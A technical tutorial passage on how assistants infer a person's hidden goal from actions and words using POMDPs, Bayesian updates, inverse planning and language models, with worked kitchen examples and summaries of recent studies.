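The goal is often the only hidden variable because it most affects which action helps. But two people with the same goal can behave differently because they believe different things. Suppose someone swapped the tea and the coffee overnight, so the tea is now on the right. A person who hasn't heard about the swap steps left with the usual probabilities, 0.8 if they want tea and 0.3 if they want coffee. For a person who has heard, the probabilities are 0.3 for tea and 0.8 for coffee. If the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to know or not, a step left has a probability of 0.55 under either goal, so it provides no evidence about the drink and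 the probability of tea stays at 0.6. An assistant that assumes the person knows would lower it to 0.36, and one that assumes the person doesn't know would raise it to 0.8.

Adding the person's beliefs to the hidden state also makes new actions useful. For example, the assistant can tell the person "the tea is on the right now", a statement that has no value in a model where people always know where things are. This applies to cases like those of Sikes and Sreedharan, whose simulated people based their plans on false beliefs.

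The hidden state can also include what the person expects the machine to do. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb may not want to cross, or may want to cross but think that the oncoming car won't stop. If the pedestrian's destination is the only hidden variable in the car's model, the car will treat waiting as evidence that the pedestrian is staying on this side. If the model also includes the pedestrian's expectation, braking early and visibly becomes useful, because it can change that expectation and so reveal the destination. The hidden state can even include the person's biases, although it is often difficult to tell a bias from an unusual goal by watching behaviour.

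Each added variable multiplies the number of hidden states. Two drinks, two beliefs about the cupboards and two levels of trust make eight combinations, and the human model needs action probabilities for all of them. Some combinations will be rare in any data the builder can collect. An extra variable is worth adding if it changes how people with the same goal behave and if knowing its value would change what the assistant does.

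### Trust as hidden state

Trust often passes both tests. A person who doesn't trust a robot will interrupt it, and a robot that expects an interruption may do better to ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, built a POMDP on this idea. A simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches through cameras. For each object, the robot either tries on its own or asks the person to steer the arm. If it tries, the person can take over or let it continue. The team scores 3 if the robot succeeds, −4 if it fails, 1 if it asks for help and 0 if the person takes over.

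Here the person's goal is known, and the only hidden variable is their trust in the robot, which is either high or low. If the robot would succeed three times in four, an attempt that the person allows is worth 1.25 on average, compared with 1 for asking for help. For the current object alone, the robot should therefore try only if the probability that the person will let it continue is above 0.8. That probability might exceed 0.8 only when trust is high, so the same robot facing the same shelf should sometimes try and sometimes ask for help.

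Unlike the goal in a hidden-goal MDP, trust changes during the task. Mangalindan and colleagues make it depend on its previous level, the robot's action, the difficulty of the object and how the last attempt went. Successes and requests for help with hard-to-reach objects count as good experiences, while failures, interruptions and requests for help with easy objects count as bad ones. The chance of each kind of experience comes from the same folding step used for the goal, a sum over the person's possible actions weighted by how likely each is at that level of trust.

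The researchers estimated the probabilities from one experiment with human participants and tested the resulting policy in another. According to the estimates, most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, especially with difficult objects. The estimates also suggested that asking for help with a difficult object can increase trust. The policy that took trust into account performed better than the best policy that ignored it, and the estimates of trust corresponded to participants' own reports.

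However, the model leaves some of the evidence unused. Its update formula adjusts the estimate of trust according to the quality of the experience, so an interruption lowers the estimate just as any other bad experience would. A full Bayesian update would also account for how likely the interruption was at each level of trust the person might have had before the experience.

### Goals that change

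Keeping the goal fixed for a whole episode is simple and lets evidence accumulate, but it gives wrong estimates when people change their minds. If the assistant assigns tea a probability of 0.99, and the person then decides on coffee and takes three steps to the right, the probability of tea is still about 0.70 after the third step. This is because the model doesn't allow the goal to change, so it treats the steps as probably a detour by someone who still wants tea.

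To allow for changes, the modeller replaces the rule that g stays the same with a probability of switching. If the person changes drinks with probability 0.05 before each step, the same three steps lower the probability of tea to about 0.23. The drawback is that older evidence counts for less. The assistant can never begin a new step more than 95% sure of the person's goal, and a person who takes a detour but still wants tea will mislead it sooner.

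Some apparent changes of goal are stages of one plan, as when a person goes for a cup and then for the coffee. A model with a goal and subgoals, which Fern and colleagues mention as an extension, can hold the goal fixed while the subgoal changes, so earlier evidence about the goal still counts. The problem is harder if the assistant's actions can change the goal, because the planner may then gain reward by changing what the person wants.

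### Predicting a person without serving them

A machine may need to know what a person wants even when it isn't assisting them. A self-driving car, for example, has to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues (2013) include pedestrians in the environment model, much as Fern and colleagues include the person they assist. The pedestrian's destination is hidden, and a human model gives their next move from their own position, the car's position and the destination. In the simplified model the team used, the destination attracts the pedestrian and the car repels them.

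The reward in a hidden-goal MDP depends on the person's goal, but here it depends only on the visible positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The car earns reward for getting past safely and loses it for collisions, speeding and delay. The pedestrian's destination matters only because it helps predict where they will be. The car can therefore treat two shops across the road as one goal if the pedestrian would cross at the same place to reach either, whereas an assistant carrying the pedestrian's shopping would have to tell the shops apart. The reward also gives no weight to the pedestrian's convenience, so a designer who wants a courteous car has to add a penalty for making people wait.

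Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a *mixed observability MDP*, a form of POMDP that separates what the planner can see from what it can't. The planner can see the states of the car and the pedestrian, so its belief only has to cover the pedestrian's destination. With four possible destinations, that is four probabilities at any moment. If the planner treated all the variables as hidden, its belief would have to cover every combination of them. With 100 possible states for the car and 100 for the pedestrian, that would be 40,000 probabilities.

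They compared their planner with two simpler ones, in simulation and on a robot golf cart. One stopped whenever a pedestrian came within a set distance. The other kept the same belief about destinations but acted as if the most likely destination were certain, like the pipelines in the previous section. If the chance that a pedestrian will cross is 0.3, that planner drives on as though they won't. The researchers report that planning with the whole belief was safer and more efficient than either alternative. Wan and colleagues' study of household instructions lacked this comparison, although the driving setting has few goals and very serious mistakes. The researchers did not compare their planner with methods designed for driving. A follow-up, *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance*, showed that a real vehicle can run such a policy on the road.

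The hidden variable in this kind of model can be something other than a destination. In a second test, the golf cart met another vehicle at a junction without signals, and the hidden variable was how cautious the other driver was.

### Several people at once

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla are all in the kitchen, and that each wants one of five drinks. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of goals. To fold three people in, the planner multiplies their human models and sums over all the combinations of their actions. If they act at the same moment as the assistant, the transition function becomes:

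F((s, g), a, (s′, g)) = Σ π₁(s, g₁, u₁) π₂(s, g₂, u₂) π₃(s, g₃, u₃) T(s, a, u₁, u₂, u₃, s′)

Here g stands for the three goals together, and the sum runs over every combination of u₁, u₂ and u₃.

The belief can be much smaller than 125 numbers. Assume that the three goals are independent at the start, that each person acts only on their own goal and on public facts, and that the assistant sees every action. Assume also that the way the world responds to an action doesn't depend on anyone's goal. After one round of actions, the new belief is then proportional to

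[b₁(g₁) π₁(s, g₁, u₁)] × [b₂(g₂) π₂(s, g₂, u₂)] × [b₃(g₃) π₃(s, g₃, u₃)]

Each bracket contains only one person's goal, so the goals remain independent and the planner can update the probabilities for each of the three people separately. It needs five probabilities per person, or 15 in all. For ten people, it would need 50 instead of almost ten million.

Choosing an action doesn't become as simple, because the assistant can fetch only one drink at a time and still has to compare Ana's likely wishes with Ben's. The reward function also has to combine what three people want into one number, so the modeller has to decide how much one person's wait counts against another's.

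People can influence one another without making their goals dependent, as long as the assistant can see the influence too. If Ben follows Ana to the left cupboard because he saw her go there, his human model should include the tendency to follow. But the assistant learns nothing new about Ana's goal from his step, since he knows no more about it than the assistant does. If Ana has instead told him in private what she wants and he goes to fetch it for her, his step is evidence about her goal, and the assistant can no longer update its beliefs about their goals separately.

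Goals can also be linked from the start, as in a family that usually drinks the same thing. A shared hidden cause can link them too. For example, if Ana and Ben have both heard that the milk is off, both become less likely to want coffee, and evidence about Ana's goal is also evidence about Ben's.

People's goals also stop being independent, given what the assistant has observed, when it sees only the combined result of their actions. Suppose Ana and Ben each independently want tea with probability 0.5, and the kettle goes on if at least one of them does. When the assistant hears the kettle, the probability for each rises to 2/3. Multiplying the two would give 4/9 for both wanting tea, but the correct figure is 1/3. If the assistant then learns that Ana wants tea, that is enough to explain the kettle, and the probability for Ben falls back to 0.5. An assistant that stored a separate probability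 for each person would leave Ben's at 2/3.

In such cases, the assistant can keep a joint table of 25 entries for Ana and Ben, whose goals the evidence has linked, and a separate list of five for Carla, instead of going back to 125 combinations.

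## Inferring the goal from actions and words

An assistant infers a person's goal by comparing the person's actions with what the human model predicts for each goal. An action that is common among people with one goal and rare among people with another shifts its belief toward the first goal. The calculation fits on one line, but building a trustworthy human model and keeping the calculation manageable when there are thousands of possible goals both take much more work.

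### The update rule

In a hidden-goal MDP, the goal stays fixed and the assistant sees everything else, so the general belief update reduces to

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(s, g, u)

The new probability of goal g is proportional to the old probability times the human model's probability of the observed action u in state s. As before, the assistant then rescales the results to add up to one. In the kitchen, where tea starts at 0.6, the numbers are:

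| What the assistant sees | Tea | Coffee | New probability of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step left | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8 |
| A second step left | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.70 = 0.914 |
| A first step right instead | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3 |

A step changes the odds between two goals only through the ratio of its probabilities under those goals. A left step is 8/3 times as likely from a tea drinker as from a coffee drinker, so it multiplies the odds of tea by 8/3, from 1.5 to 4. The order of the steps doesn't matter as long as the human model treats them as independent given the goal. A left step and a right step, in either order, bring the probability of tea to 0.53.

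A goal that reaches a probability of zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero. One surprising action can therefore permanently rule out the true goal if the human model assigns that action zero probability under that goal. Builders usually avoid this by giving every possible action at least a small probability under every goal.

### Calculating a human model from the goal

The 0.8 and 0.3 in the kitchen have to come from somewhere. One source is the assumption that people usually, but not always, do what serves their goal. A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes action u in state s with probability

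π(s, g, u) = exp(β Q_g(s, u)) / Σᵤ′ exp(β Q_g(s, u′))

Here the action's value, Q_g(s, u), is the total reward that a person with goal g can expect if they take u now and act well from then on. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly value affects the person's choice. When β is zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. For any positive, finite β, people make small mistakes more often than large ones, unlike in a model with a fixed error rate.

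Suppose the tea is three steps to the left, the coffee is three steps to the right, and each step lowers the reward by 1. A tea drinker needs three steps if they step left first and five if they step right first, so the value of stepping left is 2 higher. For a coffee drinker, the value of stepping right is 2 higher.

| β | Left step if the goal is tea | Left step if the goal is coffee | Probability of tea after one left step |
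|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The same step can therefore be anything from very weak to almost conclusive evidence of a person's goal, depending on β, which nobody can observe directly. A β of about 0.69 reproduces the kitchen example's left-step probability of 0.8 for tea drinkers, but it gives coffee drinkers a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The model fits both figures if a left step sets coffee drinkers back by only 1.2 steps on average, as it might if some of them also need a cup from the left cupboard.

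A builder can estimate β from recorded behavior, or treat it as another hidden variable and infer it along with the goal. With the second method, a person who wanders gets a low β, and their steps count for less as evidence of the goal. β also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a builder can't simply copy a value that worked in one system into another.

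Boltzmann models don't need recordings of people, and they can make predictions for a new room as soon as the planner has a map of it. Their main drawback is computation, because the planner must compute the value of the person's actions separately for each candidate goal. People also depart from rational choice in systematic ways that random noise doesn't capture, and these departures can badly mislead the assistant.

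### Recording people, or asking a language model

A builder can also fit the human model to recordings of people whose goals are known. If 160 of 200 recorded tea drinkers stepped left first, the model gives that step a probability of 0.8 for someone who wants tea. In richer settings, a neural network replaces the counts and predicts the next action from the state and the goal. Recordings capture habits that a planner would never produce, such as fetching a favorite mug from the far end of the room. But someone has to collect and label the recordings, and they may be a poor guide to behavior in a kitchen with a different layout. Raw counts are especially unreliable when the sample is small. If none of 40 recorded coffee drinkers opened the fridge, the model would give that action zero probability, and would wrongly rule out coffee the first time someone who wanted it opened the fridge.

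Some builders skip the human model and train a classifier to infer goals directly from actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) did this for one version of a cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. They trained the classifier on 10,000 simulated action sequences for each of 30 recipes, which is more labeled examples per recipe than any household will supply. It identified the correct recipe for 86.8% of held-out sequences.

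A classifier also doesn't separate how common a goal is from how people pursue it. With a separate human model, the builder can lower the starting probability of coffee for a family that never buys it, without changing the rest of the model. A POMDP planner needs predictions of the person's actions anyway, to calculate what it would learn by waiting. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models in their Minecraft study, where the differences between the models matter mostly for how the assistant acts.

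Language models can predict people's actions without new recordings or a separate planning run for each goal. The builder describes the situation and a candidate goal and asks the model what a person with that goal would do next. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot built this way. For each candidate goal, a language model lists plausible actions. It then scores how well each list fits what the person has done so far, and the robot uses that score in place of π in the update rule.

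Such a score is the language model's estimate rather than a measured frequency, and any error in it passes into the belief about the goal. Suppose an action has a true probability of 0.8 under one goal and 0.2 under another, but the language model gives 0.8 and 0.4. The action should multiply the odds of the first goal over the second by 4, but it multiplies them by only 2, so the assistant needs two such actions to shift its belief as much as one should have.

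### Inverse planning

*Inverse planning* means computing how a roughly rational person would act under each goal, then using Bayes' rule to work backwards from their actions to the goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. The paper compares it to vision, which researchers often describe as computer graphics in reverse because the brain works back from an image to the scene that produced it.

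Planning matters because the direction of a movement can be misleading. If a table stands between a person who wants tea and the left cupboard, and the only way around it is on the right, the person will first step right. An assistant that looked only at direction would take this as evidence for coffee. An assistant that planned the route for each goal would recognize the step as the start of the route to the tea.

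Baker and colleagues tested their account by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes toward possible goal objects. In the model, a figure can stand still or move in any of eight directions. The penalty is 1 for standing still or moving straight and √2 for moving diagonally, so a rational figure heads for its goal without delay. The figure chooses its moves by a softmax rule like the Boltzmann formula above. Participants judged the figure's goal while it was moving in one experiment, judged it in retrospect in another, and predicted what the figure would do next in the third.

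The researchers also varied what counts as a goal. A woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and set off on her next errand. One version of the model therefore allowed the goal to change, and another allowed subgoals before a final goal. They compared these with a simple rule based on motion cues. The changing-goal version reduces to this rule if the goal can change completely at every step, because then only the latest movement is evidence of the present goal.

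Participants' judgments supported the idea that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, and suggested that they use different notions of a goal in different situations. These judgments are evidence about observers, but an assistant needs a model of the person it observes. Observers could interpret movements as if everyone planned sensibly, even if people often move in ways that no sensible planner would choose.

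### Plan recognition with an ordinary planner

In a small maze, a computer can work out the value of every action in every position. This becomes impractical when a state consists of hundreds of facts about which object is where. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to infer goals in such settings with standard planning software, provided that the effects of actions are certain and everyone knows the starting situation.

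For each candidate goal G, the planner runs twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that achieves G and includes the observed actions O, in order. The other finds the cheapest plan that achieves G without completing that sequence. The difference between their costs is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

and the human model follows from it:

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−β Δ(G, O))

This is the same as P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))). If the observed actions are on the way to the goal, avoiding them requires a worse plan, so Δ is negative and the probability is above one half. If they are a detour, Δ is positive and the probability is below one half. The planner needs no changes, because the method adds to the planning problem a marker that becomes true once a plan has gone through all the observed actions. The first run must end with the marker true and the second with it false.

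One of their examples has three goals. M is straight above the starting point, while L and R are above it and off to either side. The person can move only up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move, and starts by moving up. L and R can each be reached in the same number of moves by going sideways first, so for these goals Δ is 0 and the probability of the move is 0.5. Someone heading for M who doesn't start by going up has to step aside and come back, which adds 2 to the cost. For M, Δ is therefore −2, and with β = 1 the probability of the move is 0.88. If the three goals start out equally likely, the probability of M rises to 0.47 and the probabilities of L and R fall to 0.27 each.

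Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method, from 2009, kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan. Going up fits an optimal plan for all three goals here, so that method would not have ranked M above the others. It also failed when people wandered. In another example, someone on an 11-by-11 grid takes a roundabout route to one of six goals. The route fits no optimal plan for any of the six, so the earlier method would have excluded them all. The newer method ranks three goals highest near the beginning, then two, and by the eleventh step only the correct one.

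The method saves work by considering only the best plan that includes the observed actions and the best plan that doesn't, ignoring how many plans of each kind there are. If a goal has four plans tied for best and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 0.5, although 0.25 would be more accurate.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on computer-generated plans for hidden goals. In a kitchen domain with three goals, the true goal was among those rated most likely in 88% of cases given a tenth of the actions, and in every case given at least half. The results were the same with a fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds, which took less than two seconds per problem. In a harder domain, where the goal was to spell one of 20 words with blocks, each problem required 40 planner runs. With a planner that guarantees the lowest-cost plan,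 this took 20 to 35 minutes on the computers of the time, and the true word was always among those rated most likely. With the fast planner, it took under a minute, but the method missed the true word every time given a tenth of the actions, and 27% of the time even given all of them. A poor plan overstates the cost of reaching a goal, which distorts the cost difference that the inference depends on.

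*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a variant that uses a ratio of costs instead of a difference. It divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. A two-step detour then lowers the ratio to 0.67 on a trip of four steps but only to 0.95 on a trip of 40, which seems a reasonable guess about how much people mind detours. But the ratio is 1 for all three goals in the example above, so this variant doesn't capture that going up points to M.

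### Adding what the person says

Words enter the update as one more factor:

b′(g) ∝ b(g) × π(s, g, u) × P(w | s, g)

The last term is the probability that a person with goal g would say w in this situation. Suppose the person in the kitchen steps left and says "could you get the milk out?" The step raises the probability that they want tea from 0.6 to 0.8. If coffee drinkers are twice as likely as tea drinkers to make this request, the request lowers that probability to 0.67.

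Multiplying the two factors assumes that the words and the action are independent given the goal, but they often aren't. If someone announces "I'm going to the left cupboard" while walking there, the formula counts one piece of evidence twice. It's also impossible to write down a probability for every sentence, because people can word a request in endless ways.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, address both problems with a system called CLIPS. Like You and colleagues, they model a person with a given goal as planning for both partners and favoring better pairs of actions, here according to the Boltzmann formula. CLIPS then runs the plan a few steps ahead, picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and turns a random handful of them into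 a command in a formal notation. A language model given a few examples of commands and their English wording estimates how likely the person's sentence is as a wording of that command. Adding this up over all the commands the plan could produce gives the overall probability of the sentence.

The language model only estimates how likely a sentence is as a wording of a command. The planner connects the command to the goal, so the language model doesn't have to infer what the person wants. CLIPS includes the person's plan in the hidden state. Words and actions both follow from that plan, so CLIPS can represent a person who announces a step and then takes it.

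Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal only from what the person does and says, even though the joint plan also covers the assistant's actions. The assistant chose those actions for its own reasons, so they are not treated as evidence about the person's goal. If they were, an assistant that has stood still so far could conclude that the person must want something that needs no help.

CLIPS was tested on 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. In one puzzle, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three, and only one of them fits with where the person is heading. Another 25 problems were set in a simulated household, where a person might put three plates on the table and ask for forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that it should bring three of each.

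| Method | Probability given to the true goal, gems | Share of help that was right, gems | Plan length relative to CLIPS, gems | Probability given to the true goal, household | Plan length relative to CLIPS, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Words taken literally | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
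| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

Inferring the goal from actions alone was hardly better than guessing randomly among the four gems, which would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. Adding actions to the words raised the true goal's probability from 0.55 to 0.74. No method could reach 1, because in some puzzles the evidence fits several gems equally well.

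In the gem puzzles, 100 participants chose the likely goals and the best way to help. CLIPS's answers correlated with the participants' average at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. A typical participant's answers correlated with that average at about 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help.

The plan lengths are weaker evidence, because the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. A real person may ask for something before having any plan. GPT-4V is an old model and saw only the last frame of each animation, so we can infer little about current multimodal models from its low scores.

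### When there are too many goals to list

CLIPS went through every candidate goal, which was practical with four gems. But a kitchen with 20 ingredients allows more than a million combinations, without counting the different ways to cook them.

One answer is for the assistant to draw a sample of, say, 1,000 goals according to their starting probabilities and update only those. After each action, it can replace unlikely goals with more copies of likely ones. This technique, called *sequential Monte Carlo* or particle filtering, keeps computation fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest it as the next step for CLIPS. Its weakness is that the sample may not include the true goal. A goal with a starting probability of one in a thousand is missing from a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time, and evidence can't raise the probability of a missing goal. The assistant therefore has to keep proposing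 new goals based on what it sees. Ghose and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this using statistics about subgoals.

Language models can propose goals that nobody has listed. In GOOD, an earlier system that Ghose and colleagues used for comparison, a language model suggests goals in plain words and plays a person who has each one. GOOD uses the resulting probabilities to update its belief, adding and removing goals as the conversation goes on. It learns only from dialogue, while Ghose and colleagues' own system, BALI, also uses the person's actions. BALI's language model keeps a short running summary of what has happened and a list of plausible goals, which it rescores after each action. The robot then looks a few steps ahead, picks an action that suits the plausible goals, and asks a question when it is unsure enough.

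They compared the systems in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated person was making one of 30 recipes and began by giving two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The robot didn't know which recipes were possible. Without asking questions, BALI ranked the right goal first 57.5% of the time, hardly better than GOOD at 56.7% or a small language model with no planner at 56.4%. But it had the right goal among its top three 98% of the time, compared with 90% for GOOD and 87% for the small model. Its robot also took only 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with about 13 for the other two. Much of the gain may therefore have come from choosing actions that suited several likely goals rather than from identifying the right one.

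Questions made the larger difference to accuracy. With about two questions per session, BALI ranked the right goal first 75% of the time with a small language model and 79% with a larger one. The paper also reports that these versions made their last wrong guess, on average, 6% to 7% of the way through a session. These results can't both be right if the researchers counted guesses the same way for both, because a system that makes no wrong guesses after that point would be right at least 93% of the time.

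In a second set of simulations, the robot had a list of the 30 recipes and used the classifier trained on 300,000 sequences. It ranked the right recipe first 68% of the time without questions and 95% with them. With questions, it also took no unnecessary steps. This suggests that a known list of goals and plenty of data are still useful, although open-ended inference is supposed to avoid the need for such preparation.

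The team also tried BALI on a real robot arm with three people from their research group. The participants said each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognize actions on camera. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds of computation, which is a long time to wait in the middle of a task.

### Language models as goal recognisers in 2026

The simplest way to use a language model is to show it the candidate goals and the person's actions and ask which goal fits best. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026), giving the models no examples or extra training. Neural networks trained on recorded plans already do well on such problems, but each needs training data from the domain where it will be used.

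The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck, and running dock robots. Each model received the formal rules of the domain, the starting situation, the candidate goals (about 14 on average), and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. It had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and only then explain its reasoning.

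For comparison, the researchers used a method based on *landmarks*, actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks observed so far. A recogniser counts as accurate if the true goal is among those it returns, so one that always returned every goal would be 100% accurate. Precision corrects for this because, even when the true goal is included, it is lower the more goals the recogniser returns.

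| Accuracy / precision (%) | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 / 39.4 | 69.0 / 63.7 | 98.8 / 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 / 27.6 | 76.7 / 54.3 | 96.9 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 / 14.9 | 45.5 / 32.1 | 78.5 / 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 / 16.4 | 36.4 / 22.6 | 44.8 / 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 / 3.0 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 24.5 / 23.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, did best among the language models. It beat the landmark method when it saw few actions, partly because it hedged by naming more goals (4.9 on average, compared with 1.3). GPT-4o was no more accurate after seeing a whole plan than after seeing a tenth of one. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that such a model relies on general knowledge about which goals are likely and fails to update on new evidence. This is a serious fault in an assistant, which has to revise its belief about the person's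 goal as the person acts.

The ranking probably depends a good deal on how long the models reasoned. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900, which left them little room to reason before giving the scores. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's frontier model at the time, and it might score higher than 78.5% with more reasoning. But more tokens don't guarantee a good answer, since Qwen produced the most and often returned nothing.

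The prompt also didn't mention that actions could be missing from the sequence. Some models noticed that a block had moved without anyone picking it up and decided that the sequence was impossible. This omission doesn't explain the errors models made when they saw the whole plan. A recogniser can then follow the actions to the end and check which goal has come true, but GPT-5.4 still missed the true goal in more than a fifth of the problems. In the dock-robot domain, where plans are longest, it missed the goal almost half the time.

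The landmark method took about three seconds per problem, faster than any of the language models. A builder who can write down the rules and the candidate goals has little reason to use a language model to pick the goal. Language models are more useful for tasks that nobody has formalized. They can also predict actions under each goal while ordinary code updates the probability of each goal.

The human–robot construction study from August 2026 is closer to this second arrangement. A person and a robot built a structure from nine colored pieces in a space four cells wide, deep and high. Each saw only a flat picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, so the person's picture was the goal the robot had to infer. The robot started with four candidate pictures, each assigned a probability of 0.25, though no participant received one of the four. GPT-5.4 nano, a small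 version of GPT-5.4, predicted and compared the person's actions as described above. It also planned the robot's moves and handled conversation. A separate rule-based program rejected physically impossible moves.

Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 with the same system without goal inference. The average probability of the right picture rose after each of the two updates that a typical session allowed. Participants' trust averaged 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after working with the full system, and 81.1 after working with the version without goal inference. With five participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The study also had no version with a Boltzmann model, so it can't show whether the language model's predictions were better or worse than a planner's.

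The third version used a policy that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, along with a partner policy trained at the same time. Four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration, and average trust fell to 57.1. In simulation, Mangalindan and colleagues found that two of the learned policies playing together finished all ten games, in an average of five steps. A learned policy paired with a language-model player finished none. The learned policies had trained only with each other, so their training did not teach them how a different kind of partner behaves.

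## Choosing actions while the goal is uncertain

Besides a belief about the person's goal, the assistant needs a way to choose actions. If it believes the person wants tea with probability 0.6, it could fetch tea, ask, or wait and watch. The best choice is the one with the highest expected total reward, which can be calculated by hand in the small kitchen example. Larger problems need shortcuts, and some fail badly when the person stops providing evidence about their goal.

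### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the person has stopped in the middle of the kitchen to read a message. Waiting now reveals nothing and lowers the reward by 0.5 each time, so the real choice is between fetching and asking. Fetching tea at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the assistant asks first, it hears the right answer nine times in ten and then fetches the drink it heard. Asking is therefore worth

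0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) − 1 = 7

If the assistant would follow either answer, asking is worth 7 whatever the belief, because the result depends only on how reliable the answer is. Fetching the likelier drink is worth 20p − 10, where p is that drink's probability, so fetching and asking are equally good at p = 0.85. After one step to the left, p is 0.8 and fetching is worth only 6, so the assistant asks. After two steps to the left, p is 0.914 and fetching is worth about 8.3, so it fetches.

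Above 0.9, asking cannot help, because tea would still be more likely even if the assistant heard "coffee". Between 0.85 and 0.9, the answer could change the assistant's choice, but the expected improvement is smaller than the penalty of 1 for asking.

The threshold follows from the rewards. If the right drink is worth R, the wrong one loses L, answers are correct with probability r and asking lowers the reward by c, the assistant should ask until the likelier goal reaches

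r − c / (R + L)

Here the threshold is 0.9 − 1/20 = 0.85. If the person is on a call and an interruption lowers the reward by 4, the threshold drops to 0.7. If instead they have an allergy and the wrong drink scores −190, the threshold rises to 0.895. It can't rise above 0.9 however harmful a mistake is, because the assistant has only one question and the answer is only 90% reliable.

In this kitchen, a pipeline that asks when its confidence in the person's goal is below 0.85 and fetches when it is above would act the same way as a POMDP planner. Its designer can use the calculation to set the threshold, but the pipeline doesn't need the planner to apply it.

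### What a threshold leaves out

A confidence threshold leaves out actions that serve several goals, like making the pie crust before asking Alice about the filling. In the kitchen, tea and coffee both need boiling water. Suppose starting the kettle before asking saves the person a delay worth 2. Boiling the water and then asking is worth 9, compared with 7 for asking straight away. The designer of a pipeline could add a rule for kettles, but would have to foresee every action that several goals share.

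A threshold also ignores evidence that is about to arrive. Suppose the probability of tea is 0.8 and the person is about to take one more step, but would stop if the assistant spoke. If the assistant waits, it will see a step left with probability 0.7, which raises the probability of tea to 0.914 and makes fetching worth 8.29. Otherwise it will see a step right, which lowers the probability of tea to 0.53, and it can then ask, which is worth 7. Waiting is therefore worth

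0.7 × 8.29 + 0.3 × 7 − 0.5 = 7.4

That is more than asking (7) or fetching (6). If the person still has three steps to take, even 0.914 isn't quite enough to act on, because waiting is worth 8.31, slightly more than fetching. The right threshold thus depends on what the person is likely to reveal next, and a planner has to recalculate it as the situation changes.

### QMDP and the assistant that waits forever

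The waiting calculation followed two possible steps. With more actions, more outcomes and more turns, the number of possible futures grows exponentially. A common shortcut, *QMDP*, avoids following them. It first works out how much each action would be worth if the goal were visible, which is an ordinary MDP for each goal, and then averages these values according to the belief:

Q(b, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(s, a)

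The planner chooses the action with the highest average. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. With the person standing still and tea at 0.6, the assumption produces the following values:

| Action | Value according to QMDP | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch tea | 2 | 2 |
| Ask | 9 | 7 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 6.5, if the assistant asks on the next turn |

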